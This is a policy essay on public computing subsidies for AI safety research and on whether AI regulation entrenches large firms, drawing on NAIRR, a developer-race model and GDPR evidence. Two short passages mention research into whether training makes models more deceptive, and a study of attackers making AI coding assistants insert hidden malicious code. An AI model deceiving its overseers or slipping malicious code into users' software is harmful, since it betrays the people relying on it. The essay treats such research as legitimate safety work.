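Some AI safety research needs very little computing power. A theorist who studies how incentives could control an AI system can work on a laptop. A group that tests a company's model by sending it questions pays only for the text it sends and receives. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample budget for a public data service that uses one of OpenAI's models. The service's operators expected to send the model 50 million tokens a month and get 75 million back, at a cost of about $16,000 a year.

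Training experiments cost far more. Another sample application was for 200 training runs, which would take 50,000 hours on graphics processors and 25,000 on another kind of chip. At $2 an hour, the graphics processors alone would cost $100,000, two-thirds of a typical first-phase SBIR award. Safety groups need repeated runs like these to test, for example, whether a training method makes models more deceptive, since they have to train some models with the method and others without it. Almost no small group can train a large model from scratch. The main run for Apertus, the public Swiss model, took about 6 million processor-hours, 120 times the sample application's 50,000 hours on graphics processors. Small groups therefore mostly experiment on small models, and their results may not hold for large ones.

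### The US research resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers time on computers they could not afford. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It combines federally funded supercomputers with services from companies, including access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In September 2025, five of its supercomputers had a total of about 1,360 NVIDIA processors of the H100 generation, though other research programmes share some of these machines.

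The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a national portal, coordinate suppliers and support users. At $7 million a year, the award would not also buy much computing power. NAIRR also has no law of its own. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reported in spring 2026 that senators had reintroduced a bill to write NAIRR into law, but the bill does not appear to have passed by early December.

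According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, universities, non-profits and public bodies can apply, but start-ups and small businesses need a federal grant first. A firm with an SBIR award would qualify, while one that relies on investors might not. Applicants must also use an institutional email address, which excludes independent researchers. Projects last up to a year and must share their results openly. Open sharing suits safety research, but a firm that hopes to sell its method may not want to publish it.

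The application can be no more than three pages long, and reviewers meet about once a month. Successful applicants hear within three months and then wait one to three weeks for access. Reviewers judge a team's experience, and applicants often fail because they cannot show that they have worked at a similar scale. A newcomer can address this with a start-up allocation, a smaller award for up to three months on one machine. NSF decides on these within two weeks, and the group can use figures from its test runs in a full application.

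Representatives of every supplier, including companies, sit on the committee that matches projects to machines, so a group that wants to look for faults in a company's model might have to show that company its plan. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but then they cannot use the companies' models. Companies can also withdraw, and by September 2025 Amazon, Google and NVIDIA had all paused their cloud services for NAIRR.

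NAIRR's published rules reserve no share of its capacity for safety. The original call listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of 13 focus areas, and the 2025 list mentions "interpretability, security and trust" alongside scientific discovery. Some relevant projects have received computing time. The National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, where researchers tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another, at Northeastern University, will let researchers across the country study the internal workings of large language models. A shared installation like this can serve many groups that could not run such a model themselves. But these projects compete for capacity with work on subjects such as pest identification and cancer treatment. NAIRR has supported more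 than 800 projects in total, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

### California, the EU and Chinese cities

CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for, is much further from helping anyone. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a 14-member consortium is to plan the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California. The plan must cover the cluster's cost, possible funding and how to choose users, and is due by 1 January 2027. But this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature provides money for it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, says the consortium cannot form until then. In August 2026, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* listed the deadline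 but no finished plan.

The law says CalCompute should advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but it sets aside no capacity for safety research. Nobody has decided who will use the cluster, so the consortium could still recommend reserving a share for that research.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU's AI Factories, which offer access to public supercomputers and related services. The Factories are meant to encourage the development and use of AI in general, and safer products are only one of many things users might build with them.

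Several Chinese cities pay part of companies' computing bills. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing set aside 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to cover up to 30% of computing costs for firms that provide services based on large AI models. Shenzhen's programme is worth 500 million yuan a year (about $70 million) and covers up to half. Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. The paper doesn't mention any of these programmes setting aside a share for safety work.

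A percentage subsidy gives most to the firms that spend most. At Beijing's maximum rate, a company with a bill of 50 million yuan would receive 15 million, while a start-up with a bill of 100,000 would receive 30,000 and have to pay the other 70,000 itself. NAIRR's allocations are better for a group with no money, because recipients do not have to pay a share of the cost.

### A race between two developers

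Cheaper computing lets a developer do more safety work, but it also lets the developer build a more powerful and perhaps more dangerous model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a mathematical model to work out which effect is larger. In the simplest version, two developers compete to lead. Each buys computing power at a price *r* and uses an amount *X* for performance and *Y* for safety. The results are

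*p = B × X^β*

*s = A × Y^α ÷ p^θ*

where *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. Odds of 9 to 1, for example, mean a 90% chance. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while *β* and *α* measure how quickly the results grow with more computing. The last parameter, *θ*, is the steepness of the trade-off between safety and performance. When it is high, a better-performing model takes much more work to make safe.

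The first developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, *p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂)*. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if neither developer causes a disaster. A disaster costs each of them *d*. The first developer therefore tries to maximise

*σ × p₁ ÷ (p₁ + p₂) − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X₁ + Y₁)*

where *σ* is the chance that neither causes a disaster, found by multiplying their separate chances of avoiding one. The second developer does the same, and the outcome is an equilibrium in which neither can gain by changing its plans alone.

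When the two developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a safe outcome more likely if

*α > θ × β*

and less likely if *α* is smaller than *θ × β*. The left side is the speed at which safety computing improves safety, and the right side is the speed at which performance computing erodes it.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that four times the computing doubles the direct result of either kind of work. A disaster costs each developer half the value of the prize, and each starts with a 90% chance of avoiding one. The government then cuts the price of computing to a quarter for both. Solving for the new equilibrium gives these results:

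| | Mild trade-off (*θ* = 0.5) | Steep trade-off (*θ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for safety | 3.4 times as much | 4.3 times as much |
| Computing used for performance | 4.4 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
| Chance that each developer avoids a disaster | Rises from 90% to 91.9% | Falls from 90% to 89.0% |
| Chance that neither causes a disaster | Rises from 81% to 84.5% | Falls from 81% to 79.2% |

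With the steep trade-off, both developers move towards safety, but the world still becomes less safe. The extra safety computing roughly doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the gain in performance divides them by about 2.3. An official who saw only that developers were using more than four times as much computing for safety would wrongly conclude that the world had become safer. The inputs are invented, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

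### Who should get the discount

A government could also offer cheap computing to only one of the two developers. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount can make a disaster almost impossible. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop chasing performance and spend heavily on safety. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, because the race is still close and the favoured developer uses some of its cheap computing to improve performance.

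When a government can afford only a moderate discount, it matters which developer is more productive at performance research, meaning which gets more performance from the same computing power. Jensen and colleagues tested a case in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and the subsidised one paid half price. With a fairly steep trade-off, the safest choice was to subsidise only the more productive developer. This widened the gap between them and eased the pressure on the likely winner, whereas subsidising the weaker developer narrowed the gap and gave both more reason to cut corners. With a very steep trade-off, subsidising neither was safest.

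This conflicts with using public computing to help smaller rivals. A competition authority would normally want to bring a weaker firm closer to the leader, but in this model that can make a disaster more likely. A small firm may be the more productive developer if it has a better training method. But the largest companies also have the most experienced staff, so following the advice would often mean subsidising the market leader.

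The result can reverse when the trade-off is mild. If each developer can cause a disaster on its own, subsidising the stronger one then pushes the weaker one to neglect safety, so helping the weaker one is better. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the stronger developer remains the better choice unless higher performance makes safety much easier to achieve.

Subsidising the more cautious developer is not always the better choice. Jensen and colleagues call a developer cautious if it believes that safety takes a lot of work. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is better if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two differ only a little, subsidising the less cautious one can do more good. This is also often true when caution means expecting a disaster to be more harmful. A careless developer that falls behind is more likely than a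 careful one to cut corners to catch up.

### Weighing the assumptions

The conclusions depend on *θ*, which nobody has measured for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with computing power at a predictable rate, but that evidence comes from a few tests on language models in 2021 and 2022. Their general claims are also unproven. They solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held every time.

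Computing is the only input in the model, although safety work may depend more on scarce researchers. If a developer cannot hire them, cheap computing will go mostly into performance, a worse result than the model predicts. The model also has one winner and a fixed prize, while in reality several AI companies can earn money at once and a better AI system can earn more. These assumptions are the weakest part of the case for a very large subsidy to one developer, because a real leader with no rival would still have a reason to keep improving performance. Finally, developers cannot enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show what happens when cheap computing attracts new competitors.

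The conflict with helping small groups is weaker for most NAIRR users, because they are not in the race. At the rate of Apertus's training run, all 1,360 of those H100-generation processors would need about eight years to train one AI model at the threshold in California's frontier law, so a programme of that size cannot create a serious rival to OpenAI. A national competitor with its own subsidised data centre, such as Canada's Cohere, is much closer to the situation in the model.

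Small groups can also help every developer at once. In the model, a developer's safety work protects only its own system, but NAIRR requires projects to share their results. A free method that made safety computing more productive would raise *A* for both developers. In the example with the steep trade-off, doubling *A* would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 79.2% back to 81%, cancelling all the harm from cheaper computing. This is a strong reason to subsidise safety research outside the leading companies, even if subsidising the companies themselves would be dangerous.

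### When a subsidy repays its cost

Jensen and colleagues ask whether cheap computing makes AI safer, but a finance ministry will also ask whether the benefits exceed the cost. Qian and colleagues study this with an economic model of one AI provider and two firms that build competing products, such as legal assistants, on the provider's AI. The firms prepare their own data and pay the provider to fine-tune the AI (train it further) on that data. They pay again each time a customer uses the product. More data improves the product but raises costs for the firms and the provider. The government covers a share of the provider's computing costs for fine-tuning.

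Consumers always gain, because the provider lowers its fine-tuning price and the firms respond by improving their products. Qian and colleagues count the subsidy as worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the public spending. That can happen only when

*F + 2D < T*

where *F* measures the cost of computing, *D* the cost of preparing data, and *T* is a threshold that depends on how strongly the firms compete. If the firms serve separate markets, the algebra gives a threshold of exactly 1.

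If *F* = 0.2 and *D* = 0.3, the total is 0.8. A 25% subsidy gives consumers about €1.18 for each euro of public money. A 50% subsidy gives them €1.03, and a 75% subsidy only €0.88, because the firms fine-tune far beyond the point where consumers value the improvement. If preparing data costs twice as much, the total rises to 1.4, and even the 25% subsidy returns only €0.74. Cheap processors do little for a firm whose main problem is its data. Qian and colleagues cite Thomson Reuters, which reportedly spent 4,000 hours of expert work on 30,000 legal questions before it could use them for fine-tuning.

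The condition also implies that computing subsidies work best when computing is already fairly cheap. A programme that wastes money today could become worthwhile as processors improve, although firms would also need it less by then.

The provider's profit always rises with the subsidy, but the firms that fine-tune its model can be left worse off. Better products attract more use, and the provider can charge more for each use. When computing is expensive, this extra charge and the cost of preparing more data can outweigh what the firms save on fine-tuning. A city that subsidised computing to help local start-ups could mainly help the company that supplies their model.

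This test is strict in one way, since it ignores the profits of the provider and the firms. It also ignores accidents, so a safety method that prevented a disaster would count only if it also made a product more attractive. This makes the test a poor guide to funding safety research.

### When the provider raises its price

Paying the customer instead of the provider does not fully solve the problem. Xu and colleagues model a subsidy that pays a provider's customer a fixed sum for each unit of use. The customer builds a product on the provider's AI model and gains experience that makes it costly to switch when a rival model later appears. The provider can charge a low fee at first to encourage use and keep the customer later, or charge a high fee immediately.

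In one of their examples, the low fee is 0.8 per unit, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. Without the subsidy, a provider may find the low fee more profitable in the long run. The subsidy increases use at either fee, but the extra use is worth more to the provider at the high fee. If this makes the high fee more profitable overall, the provider raises its fee by 1.7, more than three times the subsidy, and the customer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. The provider also publishes less of what customers need to adapt its model. The customer then invests less in its product, and society is worse off even before counting the public money spent on the subsidy.

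This happens only when the customer's experience with one model gives it a moderately strong reason to stay. When that reason is weaker, a small subsidy can lead the provider to open its model fully, which benefits the customer, the rival and the provider. The theoretical model also allows only two fees, so the provider must either change its fee by a large amount or keep it the same, whereas a real provider could choose a fee in between.

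A provider has little reason to change its public prices for a subsidy that reaches only a few of its customers. A grant programme for 60 safety groups is therefore unlikely to affect prices, while a subsidy for most of a city's AI firms is more likely to. Time on a public supercomputer avoids the problem because no private company sets the fee. If a government pays for commercial models instead, it could fix the price per token in advance, and it may also need to set a condition on openness. Xu and colleagues do not settle whether such conditions would work, since providers might decline to take part.

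### Rewards for safety and penalties for danger

A government could subsidise computing only for safety work. In the race with the steep trade-off, cutting the price of all computing to a quarter lowered the chance of a safe outcome from 81% to 79.2%. Cutting the price of safety computing alone would raise it to 83.5%. With the mild trade-off, the restricted subsidy would raise the chance to 87.5%, compared with 84.5% for the general one. The restricted subsidy also costs less, because the government does not pay for any performance research.

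A company can use the same processors for safety research or to improve performance. Suppose it already spends $10 million a year on safety computing and receives a $5 million subsidy for the same purpose. It can spend the subsidy on safety, move $5 million of its own money to performance and still report $10 million of safety work, so the subsidy has added nothing to its safety spending. To prevent this, the government would have to know what the company would have spent anyway, or pay only for work above an agreed minimum. A non-profit that does only safety research has no performance budget to move the money into.

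Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer promises a certain level of safety in return for cheaper computing. Such contracts would reward the safety achieved rather than spending labelled as safety. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos studied a similar idea in 2021, when they compared subsidies for safe developers with taxes on unsafe ones. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of that study, both can reduce risk under certain conditions, but only taxes can lead to overregulation and too little innovation.

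If the government overestimates a risk, subsidising careful developers does less harm than penalising careless ones. Suppose a careful developer needs 12 months to finish a product and a careless one needs nine. The government could remove the careless developer's advantage either by giving the careful one enough extra computing power to save three months or by imposing a penalty that delays the careless one by three months. If the skipped precaution later proves unnecessary, the penalty will have delayed a useful product, while the subsidy will have wasted only some computing time.

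Rewards also need less enforcement capacity in one respect. To fine a developer, an agency has to discover a breach and defend its evidence in court, whereas an agency offering a reward can ask the developer to prove it was careful and refuse to pay if the proof is weak. The agency still needs people who can judge that proof, and a careless developer can choose not to apply. Han and colleagues left out competition between countries, which could weaken both taxes and rewards. A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival may set its penalties too low or pay its own developers for speed.

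Rewards are more useful for small developers than for large ones. A computing award worth $100,000 could determine whether a three-person group runs an experiment, but it would not change the plans of a company that spends billions on data centres. Penalties work better on such a company if the agency can prove a breach, because an award large enough to influence it would be very expensive and could strengthen its lead.

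Reserving a share of public computing for small groups would be a simple reward to administer. A tenth of those 1,360 processors would provide about 1.2 million hours a year, enough for 23 projects the size of the 50,000-hour sample application. At $2 an hour, this would be worth about $2.4 million. NAIRR already publishes each project's summary and requires progress reports and open results, so it could check fairly easily whether the work was really about safety. It would need reviewers who understood the field, and it should let safety groups keep their proposals hidden from the companies whose models they plan to test.

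## Do rules favour large firms? Evidence from data protection law

Penalties can change how a large developer behaves, but critics say the rules behind them may also protect it from competition. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has made this charge for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a proposed body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

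In November Dario Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a power for the government to block risky training. Sacks called that plan regulatory capture too, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

The worry about queues is reasonable. A start-up with $3 million that spends $500,000 a month would use up a third of its money during a 60-day wait for a test, while a frontier developer could keep selling its previous model.

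The usual reply is that a law can exempt small firms and bind only the largest, as California's and New York's frontier laws mostly do. Sacks's own description of the market partly supports this. In a September post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Sam Altman that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If he is right, a rule that covers only the frontier would bind few companies besides those two. But he also accused them of wanting evaluators to police competitors behind the frontier, and a rule that broad could do the damage he fears.

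Since 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations of nearly every size, inside or outside Europe, handle the personal data of people in the EU. Organisations need a legal basis such as consent, must state their purpose in advance and must be able to show that they comply. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with €1 million in turnover faces the same maximum as one with €500 million.

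### Websites dropped their smaller suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites. Their software opened each home page 14 times between May and December 2018, as if from France, and recorded which outside companies the page contacted.

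The researchers measured concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of all the links between websites and suppliers, then adding up the squares. A market with ten equal suppliers would score 1,000, and a monopoly would score 10,000.

| | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
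| Concentration, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | 348 | 436 | 367 |

In the first week, the number of suppliers fell by 15% and concentration rose by 17%. About three-quarters of the fall in suppliers came within days of the law taking effect. Websites mostly kept the market leaders. When sites used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, they kept Google 98.9% of the time.

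Google and Facebook still lost business, but smaller suppliers lost proportionately more. The share of sites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

Concentration rose by 16.5% at sites without a consent tool and by 19.8% at sites with one, so users' choices explain little of the rise. Economists had expected large firms to gain because users would more readily consent to a familiar name. Instead, the websites themselves seem to have preferred the big suppliers, perhaps because those suppliers offered better products or looked legally safer.

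By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded. In advertising, which regulators criticised most, sites still used about 6% fewer suppliers on average, and concentration was still about 6% higher. These later figures are less reliable than the first-week result because Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison. The number of suppliers per site had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so without the law it might have passed 15 by December.

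### The disputed loss of phone apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report much larger effects. They collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Before the GDPR, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter. In the quarter it took effect, 600,000 did. The store lost about a third of its apps in all, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

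Fixed costs could produce this result. Suppose an app costs €1,000 to launch and earns €0.10 per user, so it needs 10,000 users to break even. If compliance adds €1,000 to the cost, it needs 20,000. If limits on targeted advertising also cut its revenue to €0.08 per user, it needs 25,000, and developers who expect a smaller audience will not launch.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of use, so consumers lost little. The new apps that were never launched could matter more, because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

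They also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one that was ready.

In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review from February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein say there is serious doubt that the GDPR caused these changes. They cite critics who note that Google was purging low-quality apps at the time, that Apple's store had no comparable wave of exits, and that Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue.

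Janßen and colleagues had argued that Google's changes came too early or too late to explain the exits. They also found that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter. This would also fit a purge by Google, which had threatened in early 2017 to hide or remove apps that requested such data without a valid privacy policy. Exit rates by location don't distinguish the two explanations either. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left, compared with 38% to 50% in six non-EU countries.

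The fall in new apps has better support, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. But the number began to fall in both stores before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app market may have been slowing for other reasons. The GDPR probably discouraged some new apps, but blaming it for the loss of a third of the store's apps would be unwise. The study also counts apps and does not measure large developers' market share, so it is better evidence that fixed costs deter small projects than that incumbents gained.

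### Investors kept their distance

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019 for technology firms in the EU with those for firms in the United States and the rest of the world. After the GDPR took effect, EU firms made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American firms.

This figure measures a gap between trends, so European investment need not have fallen. If monthly deals rose from 100 to 105 in Europe and from 100 to 142 in America, Europe would be 26% behind. Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021.

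Relative to the United States, deals by investors from outside the EU fell most, by 22%, while deals by investors from other EU countries fell by 16% and deals by domestic investors by 12%. First funding rounds, which help new firms get started, fell by 18%. According to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the main study, newer firms and those that rely on data were hurt most. The effects were much smaller between 2016, when the EU passed the law, and 2018, when it began to apply.

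A firm's compliance costs are the same whoever invests in it, so costs alone do not explain why foreign investors pulled back more than local ones. Jia, Jin and Wagman suggest that local investors had a better idea of how strictly the authorities would enforce the law. If so, part of the damage came from uncertainty, which clear guidance could have reduced.

The effects were largest in the first six months, though some lasted into 2019. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that American investors partly adapted by joining deals led by Europeans. In another version of that paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) report that Americans also led fewer deals, which may have deprived young firms of advice and contacts as well as money.

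The United States may not be a fair comparison, because an American investment boom would widen the gap even if the GDPR had no effect. Jia, Jin and Wagman found a similarly large gap between the EU and the rest of the world, which makes an American boom a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

Other research gives some idea of which firms the rules burden most. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a German study that found no fall in firms' total innovation up to 2020, but sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9% while sales of improved or copied products rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms drove this change. By contrast, among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI, perhaps because the GDPR had forced them to organise their data. The sample is too small to prove much, but a large bank can plausibly make better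 use of organised data than a start-up can.

### The rule and the way authorities apply it

These studies measure the effects of the GDPR when authorities had barely begun to enforce it. Authorities issued few fines in 2018, and none for website tracking until December 2020. Websites must have dropped their suppliers in May 2018 because they feared enforcement, and some may have taken them back when no fines for tracking followed. The figures for the end of 2018 therefore do not show that a fully enforced GDPR would leave competition unharmed.

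Comparing countries can help separate the effects of a law from the effects of how it is applied. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, researchers at a large German university hospital shared very little patient data because of complicated local compliance rules, while Dutch and Austrian practice under the same regulation seemed more supportive. In Finland, a later national law on reusing health data hindered research with medical registers, though the GDPR had not.

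Johnson and colleagues tested whether a strict regulator made a difference, using a 2008 survey in which 4,835 organisations rated their national data protection authority. Germany and Sweden ranked as the strictest, and Bulgaria and Greece as the most lenient. Websites with mostly European visitors from stricter countries restored fewer suppliers by the end of 2018, but they had also cut fewer at first. The differences were modest and the survey was ten years old, so this is weak evidence that strictness changed behaviour.

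The way the law calculates fines may have had a clearer effect. Websites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because fines depend on worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of €40 million whether it earns €50 million or €900 million of that in Europe, so it has much more reason to be cautious if it earns only €50 million there.

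Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about the remedy. Martin wants looser rules on collecting and sharing data. Von Grafenstein argues that the law is already more flexible than cautious officials and lawyers assume, and wants clearer guidance and simpler procedures. The evidence from hospitals and foreign investors favours trying von Grafenstein's approach first, because it could lower costs without removing protections. Authorities would need enough staff to answer questions.

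### Years of waiting for Ireland

In 2020, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities told the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, that they did not have enough staff, money or technical equipment.

The shortage has mattered most in Ireland. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European office normally leads the case. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, have theirs in Dublin. The Irish Data Protection Commission had about 145 staff at the end of 2020 and a budget of €19.1 million for 2021. The EU's AI Office had the same number of staff in July 2026, but the Irish authority also had to handle everyday complaints about Irish employers, shops and public bodies. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is much larger.

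Irish cases against the largest companies took years. The commission began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in September 2021. Campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect, but the commission did not announce the resulting fines, which totalled €390 million, until January 2023.

Staff shortages only partly explained the delays. Authorities in other countries can object to a draft decision, and if the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute. This took extra months in both cases but also led to much higher fines than Ireland had proposed. From 2027, an EU law adopted in 2025 will give lead authorities 15 months for most cross-border investigations, with up to 12 more for complex ones.

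France found a quicker way to fine large technology companies. Website cookies also come under an older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, which has no system of lead authorities, so the French regulator could act alone. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Settling in Ireland has often gained large technology companies time, but Johnson and colleagues point out that it has not let them escape fines.

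### Why weak enforcement can favour large firms

Slow enforcement benefits large companies more than small ones. Suppose a legally doubtful use of data earns a large company €50 million a year. If the authority takes four and a half years to reach a decision, the company earns €225 million before then, so €10 million in legal fees is a good investment. A start-up that earns €50,000 a year from the same practice cannot afford a long case, so it has to stop or hope that nobody notices.

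Vague rules make the difference larger. The GDPR mostly sets out general principles that each organisation must apply to its own case. A large company can pay specialists to work out what a principle allows, and it may already know from earlier cases how the regulator interprets it. A small firm faces a maximum fine of €20 million and has no cheap way to find out how likely a fine is, so it may give up a legal product.

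Martin and von Grafenstein describe this kind of paralysis, although their best examples come from public research rather than start-ups. At one European institution, economists had to limit their collection of online prices in case they accidentally picked up personal data from product reviews. Six years after the GDPR took effect, almost 80% of German companies in an industry survey had not fully implemented it, and about the same share said legal uncertainty was a key challenge.

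Online advertisers fully exploited the law's grey areas, and regulators mostly left them alone. Firms that took the law seriously in 2018 gave up data that bolder competitors kept.

Some small firms benefit from weak enforcement too, because an authority with few staff will rarely inspect a three-person company. But this helps only those willing to risk breaking the rules. A careful small firm can lose business both to large companies with good lawyers and to careless rivals of its own size.

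Stronger enforcement would not necessarily help small firms either. In one study that Martin and von Grafenstein cite, 72% of a well-known company's customers agreed to some data collection, but only 3.5% agreed to let it share their data with others. A new firm with no customers may depend on shared data, so strict consent rules can protect incumbents even when authorities apply them evenly.

The GDPR offers two ways to reduce uncertainty. Industry groups can write codes of conduct, and firms can have their data handling certified. The law requires authorities to consider small firms' needs in both. But according to Martin and von Grafenstein, the authorities made the procedures so complicated that firms have hardly used them.

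### What carries over to AI

The GDPR's record is weak evidence against frontier AI laws that exempt small firms, because those firms would not face the main burden that deterred small app developers. The record is more relevant to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply to firms of every size. The Act gives smaller firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, but GDPR certification shows that a concession can fail if the procedure is too difficult to use. The Commission could test its simplified forms on a few small companies before the rules take effect in December 2027.

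A rule that applies only to the largest developers can still raise costs for the firms that build on their models, though the direct effect is probably small. If a frontier developer with $10 billion in annual sales spent $50 million a year on compliance and passed it all on to customers, its prices would rise by 0.5%. A start-up that spends $200,000 a year on the model would pay an extra $1,000 a year.

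Cautious customers could be a bigger problem for smaller model developers. A bank that buys an AI product may want to know whose model it uses and whether that model is legally safe, so the start-up selling the product has a reason to choose a famous developer with a large legal department, as websites chose Google in 2018. A smaller developer could lose the sale even if the law exempts it, because customers may prefer a supplier that has passed an official check. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting exempt developers volunteer for a cheap, standard check that customers recognise.

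The market for frontier models was concentrated before most of these laws took effect, mainly because of the cost of computing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, even the lighter audit would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. An audit that cost $8 million a year would add 2.4% to the spending of a developer at that threshold, and 0.24% to the spending of one that had spent $10 billion over three years. The relative burden would be heavier for the smaller developer, but the $333 million a year in other spending is a far greater obstacle to a new competitor than the audit.

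This makes Sacks's charge fairly weak against audits with high thresholds. It is stronger against compulsory approval before release, because a shortage of testers could delay every developer awaiting approval, and companies with less cash would suffer first. It is also stronger if the leading companies can influence the tests. Sacks claims that the evaluator METR is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. A public tester with its own budget would answer that claim better than Anthropic's own rules against financial ties.

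It is too early to measure the AI Act's effect on start-ups in the same way, because its high-risk rules do not yet apply. In the German industry survey, 52% of companies said in 2024 that the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. But those answers are about data protection law, not the AI Act. A company can also easily blame a law for a project that would have failed anyway.

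The delay until December 2027 gives researchers time to collect the data on firms' products, costs and funding that they mostly lacked before the GDPR. Because the Act's concessions end at fixed company sizes, researchers could later compare firms just below a limit with firms just above it, as Howell compared applicants that narrowly won or missed a grant. The comparison would be less reliable if many firms deliberately stayed below the limit, but that would suggest the rules were discouraging small firms from growing.
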